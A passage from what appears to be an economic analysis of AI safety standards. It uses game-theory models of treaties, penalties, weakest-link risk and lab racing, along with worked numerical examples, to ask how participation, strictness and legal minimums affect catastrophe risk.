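A worked example published by FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, applies the same model to ten countries, in different units. Three countries sign, which raises the combined net benefit of all ten from 38,000 to 57,200. Full cooperation would raise it to 200,000. With other assumptions about costs and benefits, anywhere from none to all of the countries sign. But when there are many countries, a large treaty is stable only if cooperation would have gained little. One country's departure barely affects the others, so they have no reason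 to respond strongly to it.

Firms are discouraged from leaving the agreement only because the remaining members do less once one leaves. If one firm left a three-member agreement and the other two each kept supplying 3, the firm that left would get 13.5 instead of 11.5. A published standard that stays the same when adopters drop out therefore needs some outside reward to keep them. Some developers' frameworks let them relax safeguards when a rival does, which could discourage defection in the same way, though relaxing safeguards reduces safety.

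### Modest targets

The members could also agree to supply less safety than would be best for them jointly. *Modesty Pays* (Finus, 2004) and *Modesty May Pay!* (Finus and Maus, 2008) analyse treaties whose members do this. In the ten-firm example, if each of *k* members supplies *k*/2 instead of *k*, six firms stay, each supplying 3, and total safety is 22 instead of 16. Each member gets 17.5 and would get 17 if it left. A seventh firm would get about 21.4 inside the agreement and 21.5 outside, so it would not stay.

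| Share of the joint optimum | Members that stay | Each member supplies | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| 65% | 5 | 3.25 | 21.25 |
| 50% | 6 | 3 | 22 |
| 35% | 10 | 3.5 | 35 |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 20 |

Each member does about as much under a 50% target as under a 100% target, but total safety is higher at 50% because six firms take part instead of three. At 35%, all ten firms take part, so lowering the target further only reduces the total. Finus proves the same pattern for two commonly used descriptions of costs and benefits, where emissions fall as the target becomes more modest, until participation reaches its maximum.

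A firm that benefits from a strict agreement among three others will join a looser one only if it would gain more by doing so. Outside the strict agreement, its payoff is 15.5. If the looser agreement requires 75% of the joint optimum, four firms would stay in it, but each would get only 13.5, so the outsider would not join. At 65%, five firms would stay and each would get nearly 16, so it would. Finus finds the same threshold for countries. He also shows that former outsiders join an existing agreement with a looser target only if total emissions fall, in which case every country gains.

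This safeguard disappears if there is no agreement to begin with. Finus acknowledges that countries might then settle on a modest scheme that is worse than the ambitious one, though he thinks this is unlikely. Even the best outcome in the table is far below the 100 units that full cooperation would produce. In this model, no member of a self-enforcing agreement supplies more than about 3.7 times what it would supply alone, however many firms there are.

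Starting modestly may make it easier to build up later. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* shows that a small agreement can grow large over time if its members cooperate only partially. It also finds that broad, shallow and short-lived agreements leave countries better off than narrow, deep and long-lived ones.

A modest standard must still cover the right activity. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is broad support for a voluntary pledge, but the accord sets no limit on the speed of AI development. In Gan's racing model, requiring every lab to put 25% of its computing power into safety, five times the baseline share, would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. A common limit on the share of computing power that goes to capability research, chosen to suit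 the labs jointly, would reduce it to 4.1%. These figures depend on the model's invented scenario, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that whether a safety pledge limits speed may matter more than how many companies sign it.

### Waiting until enough firms have joined

Many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries have ratified them. Finus notes that almost all environmental treaties have such a clause, and cites earlier work showing that it can make agreements more successful. A safety standard could include a similar clause, so that its duties start only when, for example, the five largest developers have signed.

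A threshold makes each firm's decision matter more. Suppose the ten firms in the example agree to supply 10 each, but only if all ten sign. If one refuses, the agreement fails and that firm gets 9.5 instead of 50, so each firm signs. Without the threshold, a firm could stay out while the other nine went ahead, and would get 81.5.

The weakness is that if the tenth firm refuses, the other nine may go ahead anyway, because each gets 41.5 by continuing without it and only 9.5 by letting the agreement lapse. A firm that expects them to continue has an incentive to hold out. Barrett's *Consensus Treaties* shows that, under a somewhat weaker assumption about rationality than usual, countries will often do better with a treaty that depends on full participation. This helps explain when a "broad but shallow" treaty is better than a "narrow but deep" one.

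A threshold below full participation creates a different problem. Suppose the agreement needs six of the ten firms to join, and each member would supply 6 units of safety. Total safety would be 40, with a payoff of 22 for members and 39.5 for outsiders. Every firm wants the agreement to take effect, but would prefer to be one of the four outside it. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) describes how too many countries can wait for others to ratify a treaty, so that it never comes into force and they regret waiting.

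The Kyoto Protocol, under which industrialised countries agreed to limit their greenhouse gas emissions, could take effect only after enough countries had ratified it. Barrett (2008) judges that the protocol did little to change behaviour. After the United States announced that it would not ratify, Canada and Japan insisted on generous accounting for the carbon that their forests and land absorb. The concession kept them in the treaty but weakened its effect. Barrett attributes their position to worries about losing industry to countries outside the treaty. The ratification threshold probably also gave them more bargaining power.

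Conditional offers by a single party also have a poor record. In 1992 the European Community proposed a carbon and energy tax on condition that other rich countries adopted it, and dropped the tax when they refused. Before Kyoto, Europe offered to cut emissions by 15% if the others did, but ended up agreeing to 8%. A developer's promise to slow down if its rivals do may likewise change little on its own, though it avoids the disadvantage of slowing down alone.

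### More than one level

Another way to keep firms in a strict standard is to let them meet different levels of it. Gilligan argues that the trade-off between broad and deep agreements arises from the assumption that all members must follow the same policy. If a group of countries votes on one pollution limit for everyone, admitting reluctant countries shifts the outcome towards a looser limit. If each country can have its own limit, existing members get something in return for their own cuts when another country joins, so they may agree to cut more.

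In one of his examples, four countries would each emit 1 unit of pollution without an agreement and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the first four reduces the total to about 3.5. Adding the fifth, with an easier limit of 1.34, reduces it to about 2.2, partly because three of the original members cut further.

But Gilligan's model requires every invited country to accept before any treaty takes effect, so no invited country can refuse and still benefit from a treaty among the others. In the example, the fifth country would prefer to be left out. Setting different limits solves the problem of countries that find the common level too costly, but not that of countries that would rather benefit from others' limits without accepting one themselves.

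When a standard has several levels and firms choose their own, the lower levels can also draw adopters away from the strict one. In the example of ten developers and a fixed reward, five developers adopt a standard of strictness 12 for a reward of 60. If the standard's writers add a basic level of 3 units with a reward of 30, the five developers outside the standard adopt it, adding 15 units of safety. But two of the five strict adopters would earn more by moving down, and their move removes 18 units, so total safety falls from 60 to 57.

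The result is better if the new level is added above one that every developer already meets. If all ten developers have adopted a standard of strictness 6, adding a level of 12 with a reward of 80 would attract the three with the lowest costs and raise total safety from 60 to 78. Adding a lower level can also help if developers fall into two groups with very different costs. If five developers paid 1 per unit and five paid 10, the lower level would bring in the high-cost group without drawing the others away from the stricter level, and total safety would rise from 60 to 75.

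Lower levels may also look bad to customers. *Fear of rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) analyses certifiers that offer several grades and do not disclose rejections. Sellers that fail at the top grade apply for the next one down, which stigmatises the lower grades. A developer with the basic badge might then seem to have failed the strict test, and may prefer no badge.

Firms are less able to move down a level if their level depends on something they cannot easily change. In this respect, the revenue test in California's SB 53 works better than letting firms choose a badge. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered standards for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It suggests that government AI safety institutes develop the risk thresholds and test methods, because formal certification is slow compared with AI development. If test results decide how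 a developer may release a model, the developer cannot choose the easiest tier, although it might influence the tests.

The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, set easier limits for poorer countries at first. They had to reach the same end point as rich countries, but received money towards their costs. Barrett (2008) considers this one reason the treaty worked.

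### Penalties and participation

All the firms in these examples comply with a standard once they adopt it. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, distinguishes two kinds of free riding, staying out of an agreement and breaking its rules after joining, and notes that most models examine only one. A penalty for breaking the rules can lead more firms to stay out.

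Suppose the ten developers again face a strictness of 6 and a reward of 60, and an inspector catches half of the firms that cheat but wrongly penalises 5% of those that comply. With a penalty of *F*, a developer whose cost is *c* per unit of strictness can expect 60 − 6*c* − 0.05*F* if it complies, 60 − 0.5*F* if it signs and cheats, and nothing if it stays out.

| Penalty | Firms that sign | Firms that comply | Total safety |
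|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 10 | 4 | 24 |
| 100 | 10 | 7 | 42 |
| 200 | 8 | 8 | 48 |
| 400 | 6 | 6 | 36 |

With no penalty, every firm signs and none complies. A moderate penalty makes cheating less attractive. Once the penalty is large enough, nobody cheats, and further increases only drive away honest firms that fear a mistaken finding. Better inspection reduces this trade-off. If the inspector caught 90% of cheats, a penalty of 100 would make nine firms comply, for a total of 54. If the inspector made no mistakes, all ten would comply with a penalty of 200.

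Members may also respond to a penalty by negotiating easier rules. Barrett's 2008 article argues that a treaty must achieve participation, compliance and substantial change at once, and that strengthening one often weakens another. The Kyoto Protocol required a country that exceeded its emissions limit to make up the excess plus 30% in the next period, but this penalty was weak because the country could negotiate a generous limit for that period before agreeing to it.

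Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol in December 2011 shows how hard it is to separate these effects. According to DW's *Quitting Kyoto*, the government wanted to avoid about $13.6 billion in penalties for missing its target. In a statement reported by the research institute IISD (2011), the environment minister, Peter Kent, gave another reason, that the protocol did not require the United States or China to cut emissions. He also said that withdrawing formalised a position the government had held since 2006. The penalty may have influenced the timing, but Canada had already stopped trying to comply.

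The wider evidence is more encouraging. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) compares more than 200 global environmental treaties. Fewer countries ratified treaties with specific obligations, but monitoring and enforcement provisions had no significant effect on ratification. Assistance to members and procedures for settling disputes increased ratification. The researchers recognise that the hardest problems may never lead to a treaty. Negotiators may also include enforcement only where they expect countries to accept it, so the finding on enforcement does not mean that countries would accept heavy penalties in every treaty.

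A penalty can increase participation if it also applies to those who stay out. The Montreal Protocol banned its parties from trading ozone-depleting substances, and products containing them, with other countries. Barrett reports that the parties never had to impose the ban because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because a ban would also have protected the parties from losing production to countries outside the treaty. An open-access standard would need large customers, insurers or governments to impose a comparable sanction.

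## How non-adopters and rivals shape the overall risk

The overall risk to the public depends on how much safety firms supply in total, how the dangers at individual firms combine, and how rivals react when some firms become more careful. The same total amount of safety across ten firms can therefore leave the public with very different levels of risk.

### Three ways for risks to combine

Risks may add up across developers. If each developer could cause an accident independently of the others, every firm that becomes more careful reduces the total risk.

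The overall risk may depend on the least careful firm. Someone who wants help building a weapon can turn to whichever AI model has the weakest safeguards, and stronger safeguards on the other models will not stop them. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian compares this kind of problem to defending a city whose wall is only as good as its lowest point.

The first company to build far more capable AI may gain a decisive lead, in which case its precautions would affect the overall risk more than any other company's.

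The table below applies all three to the same invented example. Ten equal firms face a strict standard, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% if none adopts it and 5% if all do. In the last column, a firm that follows the standard is also half as likely to arrive first as one that ignores it.

| Firms that adopt | Risks add up | Least careful firm sets the risk | First to arrive sets the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
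| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 12.8% | 20% | 15% |
| 7 | 9.8% | 20% | 11.9% |
| 9 | 6.6% | 20% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

With five adopters in the race, there is a one-in-three chance that one of them arrives first and a two-in-three chance that another firm does. The risk is therefore 1/3 × 5% plus 2/3 × 20%, or 15%.

Suppose the standard's writers could instead offer a mild standard that all ten firms would adopt, bringing the risk to 12%. The strict standard would lead to a lower risk only if at least six firms adopted it when risks add up, at least seven in the race, and all ten when the least careful firm sets the risk.

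### When the least careful firm sets the risk

With weakest-link risk, partial adoption achieves nothing, so the best voluntary standard is the strictest one that every developer will adopt. In the example with ten developers and a fixed reward, that strictness was 6. If it were raised to 12, five developers would not adopt the standard and the whole benefit would be lost.

Careful firms also have little reason to do more than the least careful one. Suppose two firms each gain 1 if a shared system works, and the chance of failure is *e*^(−*x*), where *x* is the effort of whichever firm does less. A unit of effort costs one firm 0.1 and the other 0.5. The high-cost firm stops once the chance of failure has fallen to 50%, because further effort would cost it more than it gained. The low-cost firm would prefer 10%, but it can't lower the chance of failure by itself, so it stops at 50% too. If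 the two firms decided together, they would reduce it to 30%.

Varian shows that when firms' costs differ, a system whose reliability depends on the firm making the least effort tends to become less reliable as more firms join, because a larger group is more likely to include one with very high costs. When reliability depends on the firms' combined effort, adding firms tends to make the system more reliable, since the firm with the lowest costs does the work and the rest free ride.

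The firms could also end up with less precaution than they are willing to sustain, because if each expects the other to do little, neither gains by doing more. Varian considers the highest sustainable level the natural outcome, and notes that a legal standard of care can help firms settle on it. A voluntary standard may help in the same way. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) describes a different solution, in which a firm commits in advance to match the lowest level that anyone else chooses, so it never takes precautions that a careless rival has made useless.

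These firms have no reason to want a rival to fail. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, adds a contest between them. Each firm chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Beyond some level of looseness the technology causes a catastrophe for everyone, but nobody knows in advance where that level is. The chance of catastrophe therefore depends only on the loosest choice. If no catastrophe happens, firm *i* wins a prize with probability

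*x*ᵢ^α / Σ*x*ⱼ^α

where *x* is a firm's looseness and α is how strongly an advantage in the technology decides the contest.

A firm that is more careful than its loosest rival can relax its restrictions to that rival's level without adding risk, and doing so improves its chance of winning. All the firms therefore end up equally loose, even if some care much more about safety than others. The firm that values the prize most determines the level, because it is the most tempted to loosen its restrictions further.

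If the chance of catastrophe rises in proportion to looseness, the lowest risk that two firms can sustain is

1 / (1 + 4(1 + π/2)/(απ))

where π is the value of the prize to the keener firm, as a fraction of what a catastrophe would cost it. With α at 30, two firms that both value the prize at a hundredth of the cost of a catastrophe would accept a risk of about 7%. If one of them valued it at a tenth, the risk would be about 42%, whatever the other firm preferred. With α at 3, so that a technical lead counts for much less, the figure of 42% falls to about 7%.

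A careful firm that adopts a strict standard in this contest lowers its chance of winning without gaining any safety, so it is likely to abandon the standard. A shared standard can still be useful if it is set at a level that the firm most eager to win will accept. In the model, it is always possible for every firm to end up completely reckless, and a published standard gives the firms a safer outcome to agree on.

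Polborn also finds that the danger is greatest with two competitors, provided that a firm would lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain from winning. With more competitors, a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide whether a firm wins, but a catastrophe is just as bad for the firm. This seems to contradict Polborn's later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, in which having more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed. The models differ in what an additional firm does. In the earlier one, it adds a rival but no new source of danger, since the same unknown limit applies to everyone. In the later one, it also divides the industry's resources, leaving each firm with less to spend on both speed and safety.

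The assumption that restraint has no downside except reduced competitive strength also matters. Polborn expects that if looser technology were expensive to build, firms with much less interest in the prize would be more cautious than the leaders. Their caution still would not lower the overall risk, because the loosest firm would determine it.

### When the first firm to arrive sets the risk

In a race, a standard that slows its adopters gives an advantage to firms that ignore it. The overall risk therefore depends on how much the standard slows adopters as well as how many firms adopt it. If the strict standard in the ten-firm example did not slow adopters, five of them would bring the risk down to 12.5%. If it made each adopter a tenth as likely as a non-adopter to arrive first, five would bring the risk down only to 18.6%. Even nine would leave it at 12.9%, still higher than under the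 mild standard, because the one remaining firm would have a better than even chance of winning.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which became a journal article in 2016, gave an early formal account of this problem. Each team in their model has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and the chance that this AI causes a disaster is one minus that team's safety level. If no team knows how capable it or anyone else is, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, and the risk of disaster is

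1 − μ/(*en*)

where *n* is the number of teams, *e* is how much a team minds losing to another, and μ is how widely capabilities vary compared with what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions. If μ is 1 and the teams are so hostile that losing is as bad as a disaster, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. The risk falls if teams mind losing less or if capability matters more than cutting corners.

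They also found that teams generally take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, which would be a reason for caution about disclosure standards. But this result depends on assuming that the slightest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption and find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads are more decisive. Public knowledge of capabilities makes close rivals compete harder, but it also shows rivals who are far apart that they have little reason to cut corners. This second effect is stronger when small leads are less decisive.

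Carelessness by the firms that lose the race can also add to the risk, as it would if several firms released powerful systems. The more the losers matter, the more dangerous the race becomes. Firms that are behind cut more corners, and each firm can rely more on the other's precautions. A standard that covers only the likely winner would therefore miss part of the danger.

Slowing adopters down can increase their rivals' chance of winning, while speeding them up could reduce the overall risk. If cheaper computing power or government contracts made adopters twice as likely as non-adopters to arrive first, five adopters would bring the risk in the ten-firm example down to 10%, though rivals may respond. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidising a safety-conscious developer makes the industry safer if its competitors care little enough about safety. If the competitors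 have similar attitudes to risk, it is unclear whom to help, if anyone. When safety greatly reduces performance, giving no subsidy can be the safest choice.

### When one lab slows down alone

The ten-firm example also assumes that firms outside the standard carry on exactly as before. The racing model of Gan, which showed earlier why a lab deciding alone has so little reason to delay, can also be used to examine how its rivals respond when it does. Three labs divide their computing power between serving customers, researching capabilities and researching safety. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At each moment, the danger at a lab is proportional to

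[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) · *v*] · *e*^(−*S*)

where *F* is the lab's capability, *v* the speed at which capability is growing, and *S* its accumulated safety knowledge. The term *h* is the danger of having a model that capable in use, and *k* the danger of training a stronger one. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. A slower lab thus spends more months exposed to danger but knows more about safety at each stage.

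The total danger is the sum of the dangers at the three labs, which is the most favourable case for partial adoption. Gan bases the main inputs partly on a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the race at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project |
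| Chance of catastrophe if a regulator caps each company's risk | 40% | AI Futures Project |
| Computing power for capability research, safety and customers | 50%, 5% and 45% | Assumed |
| The prize's share of what the industry stands to gain | 50% | Assumed |
| Effect of a one-year lead on a lab's odds against a rival | 2.5 times | Chosen so that racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research |

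If the labs agreed on one research share to maximise their joint payoff, they would cut capability research to 0.06% of their computing power. The race would then last 69 months and the risk would fall to about 6%. If only one lab cut its research to that level, the risk would fall by about 27% as much.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab restrains itself | Risk if all three do | Share of the joint gain that one lab achieves |
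|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals slow down only a little. If they had kept their research at 50%, the risk would have been about 61% by these figures, so their response accounts for about four percentage points of the improvement. Most of the improvement comes from the restrained lab, which removes nearly all of its own third of the danger.

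Rivals could even speed up in response. When one lab falls behind, the others become more likely to win the prize, so they have more to lose from a catastrophe. That encourages caution, but their changed odds can also make another month's lead more valuable. Gan shows that, for a small amount of restraint, the rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, where *N* is the number of labs. They speed up if it is worth less, and do not react if it is exactly at that boundary. With two labs, the rival always slows down. For rivals to slow down with three labs, the prize must be worth more than 3 times that amount, and with four, more than 8 times. The inputs in the table put the labs exactly at the boundary for three, so the rivals barely react to a small cut and slow down only after a large one.

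A lab that adopts a strict standard alone cannot count on its rivals to follow, even when they all know that a catastrophe would ruin them. Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic than Gan because the firms in their model can watch one another and change speed at any time. In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share for the whole race, so it cannot slow down on condition that the others do the same.

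### When safety work makes racing more attractive

In Gan's model, a standard that requires more safety research but doesn't limit speed would lead racing labs to go faster. The labs keep speeding up until another month of delay by all of them would lower the accumulated hazard by 0.083, about 6% of its total at full speed. More safety research makes speed less dangerous, so they reach that point at a higher speed.

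If a rule required every lab to put 10% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise the share they spend on capability research from 50% to 58.9%, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 67.5%. At the 25% safety share discussed earlier, the risk falls to 53.6%, but labs put all their remaining computing power into capability research, leaving none for customers.

The same thing happens if safety research becomes more productive, for example because labs share better tools. In the next table, the second column shows what the risk would be if labs kept their research share at 50%, and the last column shows how much of the improvement they lose by racing faster.

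| Productivity of safety research | Risk at the old speed | Research share labs choose | Risk at the new speed | Share of the improvement lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

At double the productivity, labs have already moved all the computing power they can into research, which limits how much of the improvement they can lose. Better safety research lowers the risk in every row, so the labs' response reduces the benefit without reversing it. Drivers of safer cars may similarly take more risks.

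Gan applies these results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called the accord morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Because the accord does not limit labs' speed, in the model it can reduce risk only by getting labs to do more safety research or by making that research more productive, and labs would offset part of either improvement by racing faster. Turning the accord into law would make its controls compulsory but would not remove the reason to race. The model does not cover how well the audits would work, for instance in catching a dangerous system before its release.

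In this scenario, labs race mainly to win the prize for being ahead. If the prize did not depend on speed, labs would put only 0.33% of their computing power into capability research and the risk would be 12%, even though each still ignored the danger it imposed on the others. If each lab took full account of that danger but still competed for the prize, the risk would be 33%. A standard that makes labs more aware of the harm they might cause would therefore leave much of the risk in place.

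Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, so labs would slow to the pace they would choose together. In practice, labs usually publish after a delay and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Publishing only safety research would not slow labs to that pace, because they would still compete for the lead.

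### How much depends on the assumed scenario

The model cannot show that racing labs would put half of their computing power into research, because Gan chose the value of a head start to produce that result. The table below shows what happens when other inputs change, with the value of a head start held fixed except where noted.

| Scenario | Research share when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
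|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| Head start matters half as much | 8% | 49% | 6% |
| Head start matters twice as much | 95% | 81% | 6% |
| Two labs | 11% | 53% | 6% |
| Four labs | 95% | 81% | 6% |
| Full-speed race lasts 9 months | 95% | 77% | 10% |
| Full-speed race lasts 36 months | 33% | 66% | 4% |
| Risk at full speed is 25%, with the head start's value chosen again | 50% | 25% | 4% |

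Racing is much more dangerous than a common rule in every row, but the research share ranges from 8% to 95%. The model's explanation for racing also changes when the danger is lower. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, labs would put more than half of their computing power into research even with no prize for speed, because the danger is too small to outweigh what they lose by waiting. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, but these do not assume a full-speed race, so they probably understate the risk at full speed.

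The estimate that one lab achieves about a quarter of the joint reduction seems less sensitive to the level of danger. If the rivals did not respond, one restrained lab would achieve about 20% of the joint reduction when the full-speed risk is 75%, and about 31% when it is 25%, mainly because one of three labs can remove only its own share of the danger. The true figure could be higher or lower depending on how the rivals respond, which depends on the size of the prize and the number of labs.

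The common rule in these comparisons is extreme, since it would almost stop capability research for years. If the labs could delay the end of the race by at most 12 months, the best common rule would lower the risk from 75% to 47%. That is still better than the 57% achieved when one lab almost stops its research alone, but by a much smaller margin than under the extreme rule.

The case for slowing down also depends on safety research making progress in the meantime. If safety knowledge did not grow over time, slower development would only prolong the labs' exposure to danger, and even labs that decided together would choose to go faster. If safety research were only three-quarters as productive as Gan assumes, racing labs would put 95% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk would be 89%.

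## How a legal minimum changes firms' choices

Under a legal minimum, a firm can no longer choose to stay outside the standard. In the example of ten developers and a fixed reward, a voluntary standard requiring 12 units of safety attracted the five developers with the lowest costs, and the other five did nothing. If a law required 12 units from all ten and they all obeyed, total safety would double from 60 to 120 units.

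### What the extra safety costs

The ten developers would pay 660 in total to meet the legal minimum, compared with the 180 that the five volunteers paid. The five that would not have volunteered would pay the extra 480. Their 60 units of safety would cost 8 each on average, compared with 3 each for the volunteers' 60 units, because the law brings in the developers that find safety most expensive. The developer with the highest costs would go from paying nothing to paying 120.

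The volunteers may also be worse off, because customers have less reason to pay the reward of 60 once every supplier must meet the standard.

Whether the law is worth its cost depends partly on how risks combine. If a unit of safety is equally beneficial at every developer, the law is better than the voluntary standard only if a unit is worth more than 8 to the public. Below that, the five reluctant developers would spend more on precautions than the precautions are worth. If the overall risk depends on the least careful firm, only the law reduces it.

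### When a firm complies

A firm that breaks the law saves the cost of complying and risks a penalty. If it cares only about money, it complies when

*c* · *s* ≤ *p* · *F*

where *c* is its cost per unit of safety, *s* the strictness of the law, *p* the chance that the authorities catch and punish a violation, and *F* the penalty. The table applies this to a legal minimum of 12, assuming that the reward has disappeared.

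| Expected penalty (*p* × *F*) | Developers that comply | Total safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 2 | 24 |
| 60 | 5 | 60 |
| 90 | 7 | 84 |
| 120 | 10 | 120 |

An expected penalty of 60 has the same effect as a reward of 60. Making a standard compulsory therefore ends the trade-off between strictness and participation only if the expected penalty is at least as large as the most reluctant firm's cost of complying. With an expected penalty of 120, raising the minimum from 12 to 20 would leave only six of the ten developers complying, and total safety would stay at 120. The trade-off would disappear if the penalty grew with the shortfall. If a developer expected to pay 10 for each missing unit of safety, none of the ten would save money by falling short, however strict the law.

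*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a similar condition for India's data protection law. It supposes that compliance costs a firm 100 million rupees a year, and that a firm that fails to protect its data risks the maximum fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion. If there is a 15% chance that a breach occurs and the regulator punishes it, breaking the law costs the firm 525 million on average, so it complies. It would comply at any chance above about 2.9%. With fines that large, compliance depends mainly on the regulator's capacity to detect violations.

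A frontier developer may lose more by complying, because the largest cost of doing so can be a delayed release. If compliance cost the firm in the Indian example 1 billion rupees, the chance of punishment would have to be at least 29% to make complying worthwhile.

A firm can also affect the regulator's chance of catching a violation. In the model of *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), the firm selling an AI system chooses how easy the system is to audit, and the regulator can penalise harm only if there is evidence. A larger fine therefore gives the firm more reason to leave little evidence. Regulators can counter this by setting a minimum for auditability or by paying for independent audits.

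Once fines reach a certain level, further increases may also bring smaller and smaller improvements in compliance. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) finds this pattern when it models an auditor who checks whether an AI company has removed people's data from a trained model at their request.

Many firms break legal minimums in industries that are much easier to inspect than frontier AI. *Minimum quality standard regulation* cites one study in which about 20% of child care centres broke rules such as limits on group size, often by a wide margin, and another in which, by 2003, 27% of California's nursing homes fell short of minimum staffing levels. Most economic models of minimum standards still assume that every firm complies.

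### Firms that leave

A firm can also respond to the law by closing or moving. Suppose the ten developers share a profit of 1,000 equally before paying for safety. A minimum of 12 costs the tenth developer 120, more than its share of 100, so it quits. The other nine take over its customers, and each one's share rises to 111, which is just enough to cover the ninth developer's costs of 108. A minimum of 20 would leave seven developers.

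A developer that stops building models no longer endangers anyone, but one that moves to a country without the law still endangers people. If the overall risk depends on the least careful firm, one firm that relocates can undo the law's whole benefit.

The preliminary paper *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) raises a similar concern about the EU's AI Act, because firms may release models earlier in places where the Act does not apply. A law can limit relocation by covering every model sold in its market, wherever the developer is based. A developer can then avoid the law only by giving up the customers in that market, which is expensive if the market is large.

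In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a minimum safety level raises investment in safety whether it applies to the provider of a language model or to the companies that use it. But a strict minimum reduces profits, which may slow the uptake of AI or lead the provider, on which many other firms depend, to leave the market.

### Firms that would do more than the law requires

A legal minimum can change what the most careful firms do. Suppose legislators set a minimum of 6 units, every developer complies, and the voluntary standard of 12 stays in place. Each developer has to pay for the first 6 units anyway, so meeting the voluntary standard means paying for only 6 more.

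| Reward for reaching 12 | Developers at 12 | Developers at 6 | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| 30 | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| 12 | 2 | 8 | 72 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 60 |

If customers keep paying the full reward, the low minimum makes the stricter standard affordable for every developer, and total safety is as high as under a legal minimum of 12. If customers decide that obeying the law is good enough, the reward disappears and the low minimum becomes the norm. Total safety is then 60, the same as under the voluntary standard alone, although the least careful developer supplies 6 units instead of zero. With a minimum of 3 and no reward, total safety would be 30, half of what the volunteers supplied before the law.

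Competition may instead lead a firm that already meets a legal minimum to raise its quality further. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, analysed firms that pay a fixed cost for quality and then compete on price. Such firms choose different qualities to weaken price competition. A minimum forces the low-quality firm to raise its quality, and its rival then raises its own to restore some of the gap. The gap still narrows, so price competition intensifies and prices fall relative to quality.

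The table gives a numerical example with two firms, in arbitrary units. Buyers' valuations of quality are spread evenly, and the fixed cost is half the square of quality.

| | No minimum | Minimum quality of 0.080 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the weaker firm | 0.048 | 0.080 |
| Quality of the stronger firm | 0.253 | 0.260 |
| Price of the stronger firm | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Share of buyers who buy | 79% | 81% |
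| Combined profit | 0.0260 | 0.0199 |

The stronger firm raises its quality by only 2.5%, so most of the improvement comes from the weaker one. Combined profit falls by almost a quarter. In *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell also find that a minimum raises both firms' quality and total welfare but reduces industry profits, which gives firms a reason to resist it.

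Ronnen's result depends on how firms compete. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, finds that a mild minimum reduces total welfare if firms compete on quantity. Frontier developers set prices, but they also decide how much computing capacity to build, which is closer to competing on quantity. In Ronnen's model, buyers also notice quality and pay for it, whereas few customers would pay extra for an AI model less likely to harm strangers. Ronnen considers the case for a minimum stronger when high-quality products also benefit outsiders, as safety products do.

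### When buyers cannot judge quality

Customers who care about safety may be unable to tell which products are safe. Leland studied such markets in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), with licensed professions in mind. Buyers in these markets pay a price that reflects average quality. The best sellers, who could earn more elsewhere, leave. Average quality then falls, which lowers the price, and more sellers leave.

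Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A seller of quality *q* could earn *q* elsewhere, and buyers would pay up to 1.5*q* if they could see the quality, so every sale could benefit both sides. If buyers can't see quality and all sellers take part, average quality is 0.5 and buyers pay 0.75, so sellers above 0.75 leave. The average then drops to 0.375 and the price to about 0.56, and this continues until nobody is selling.

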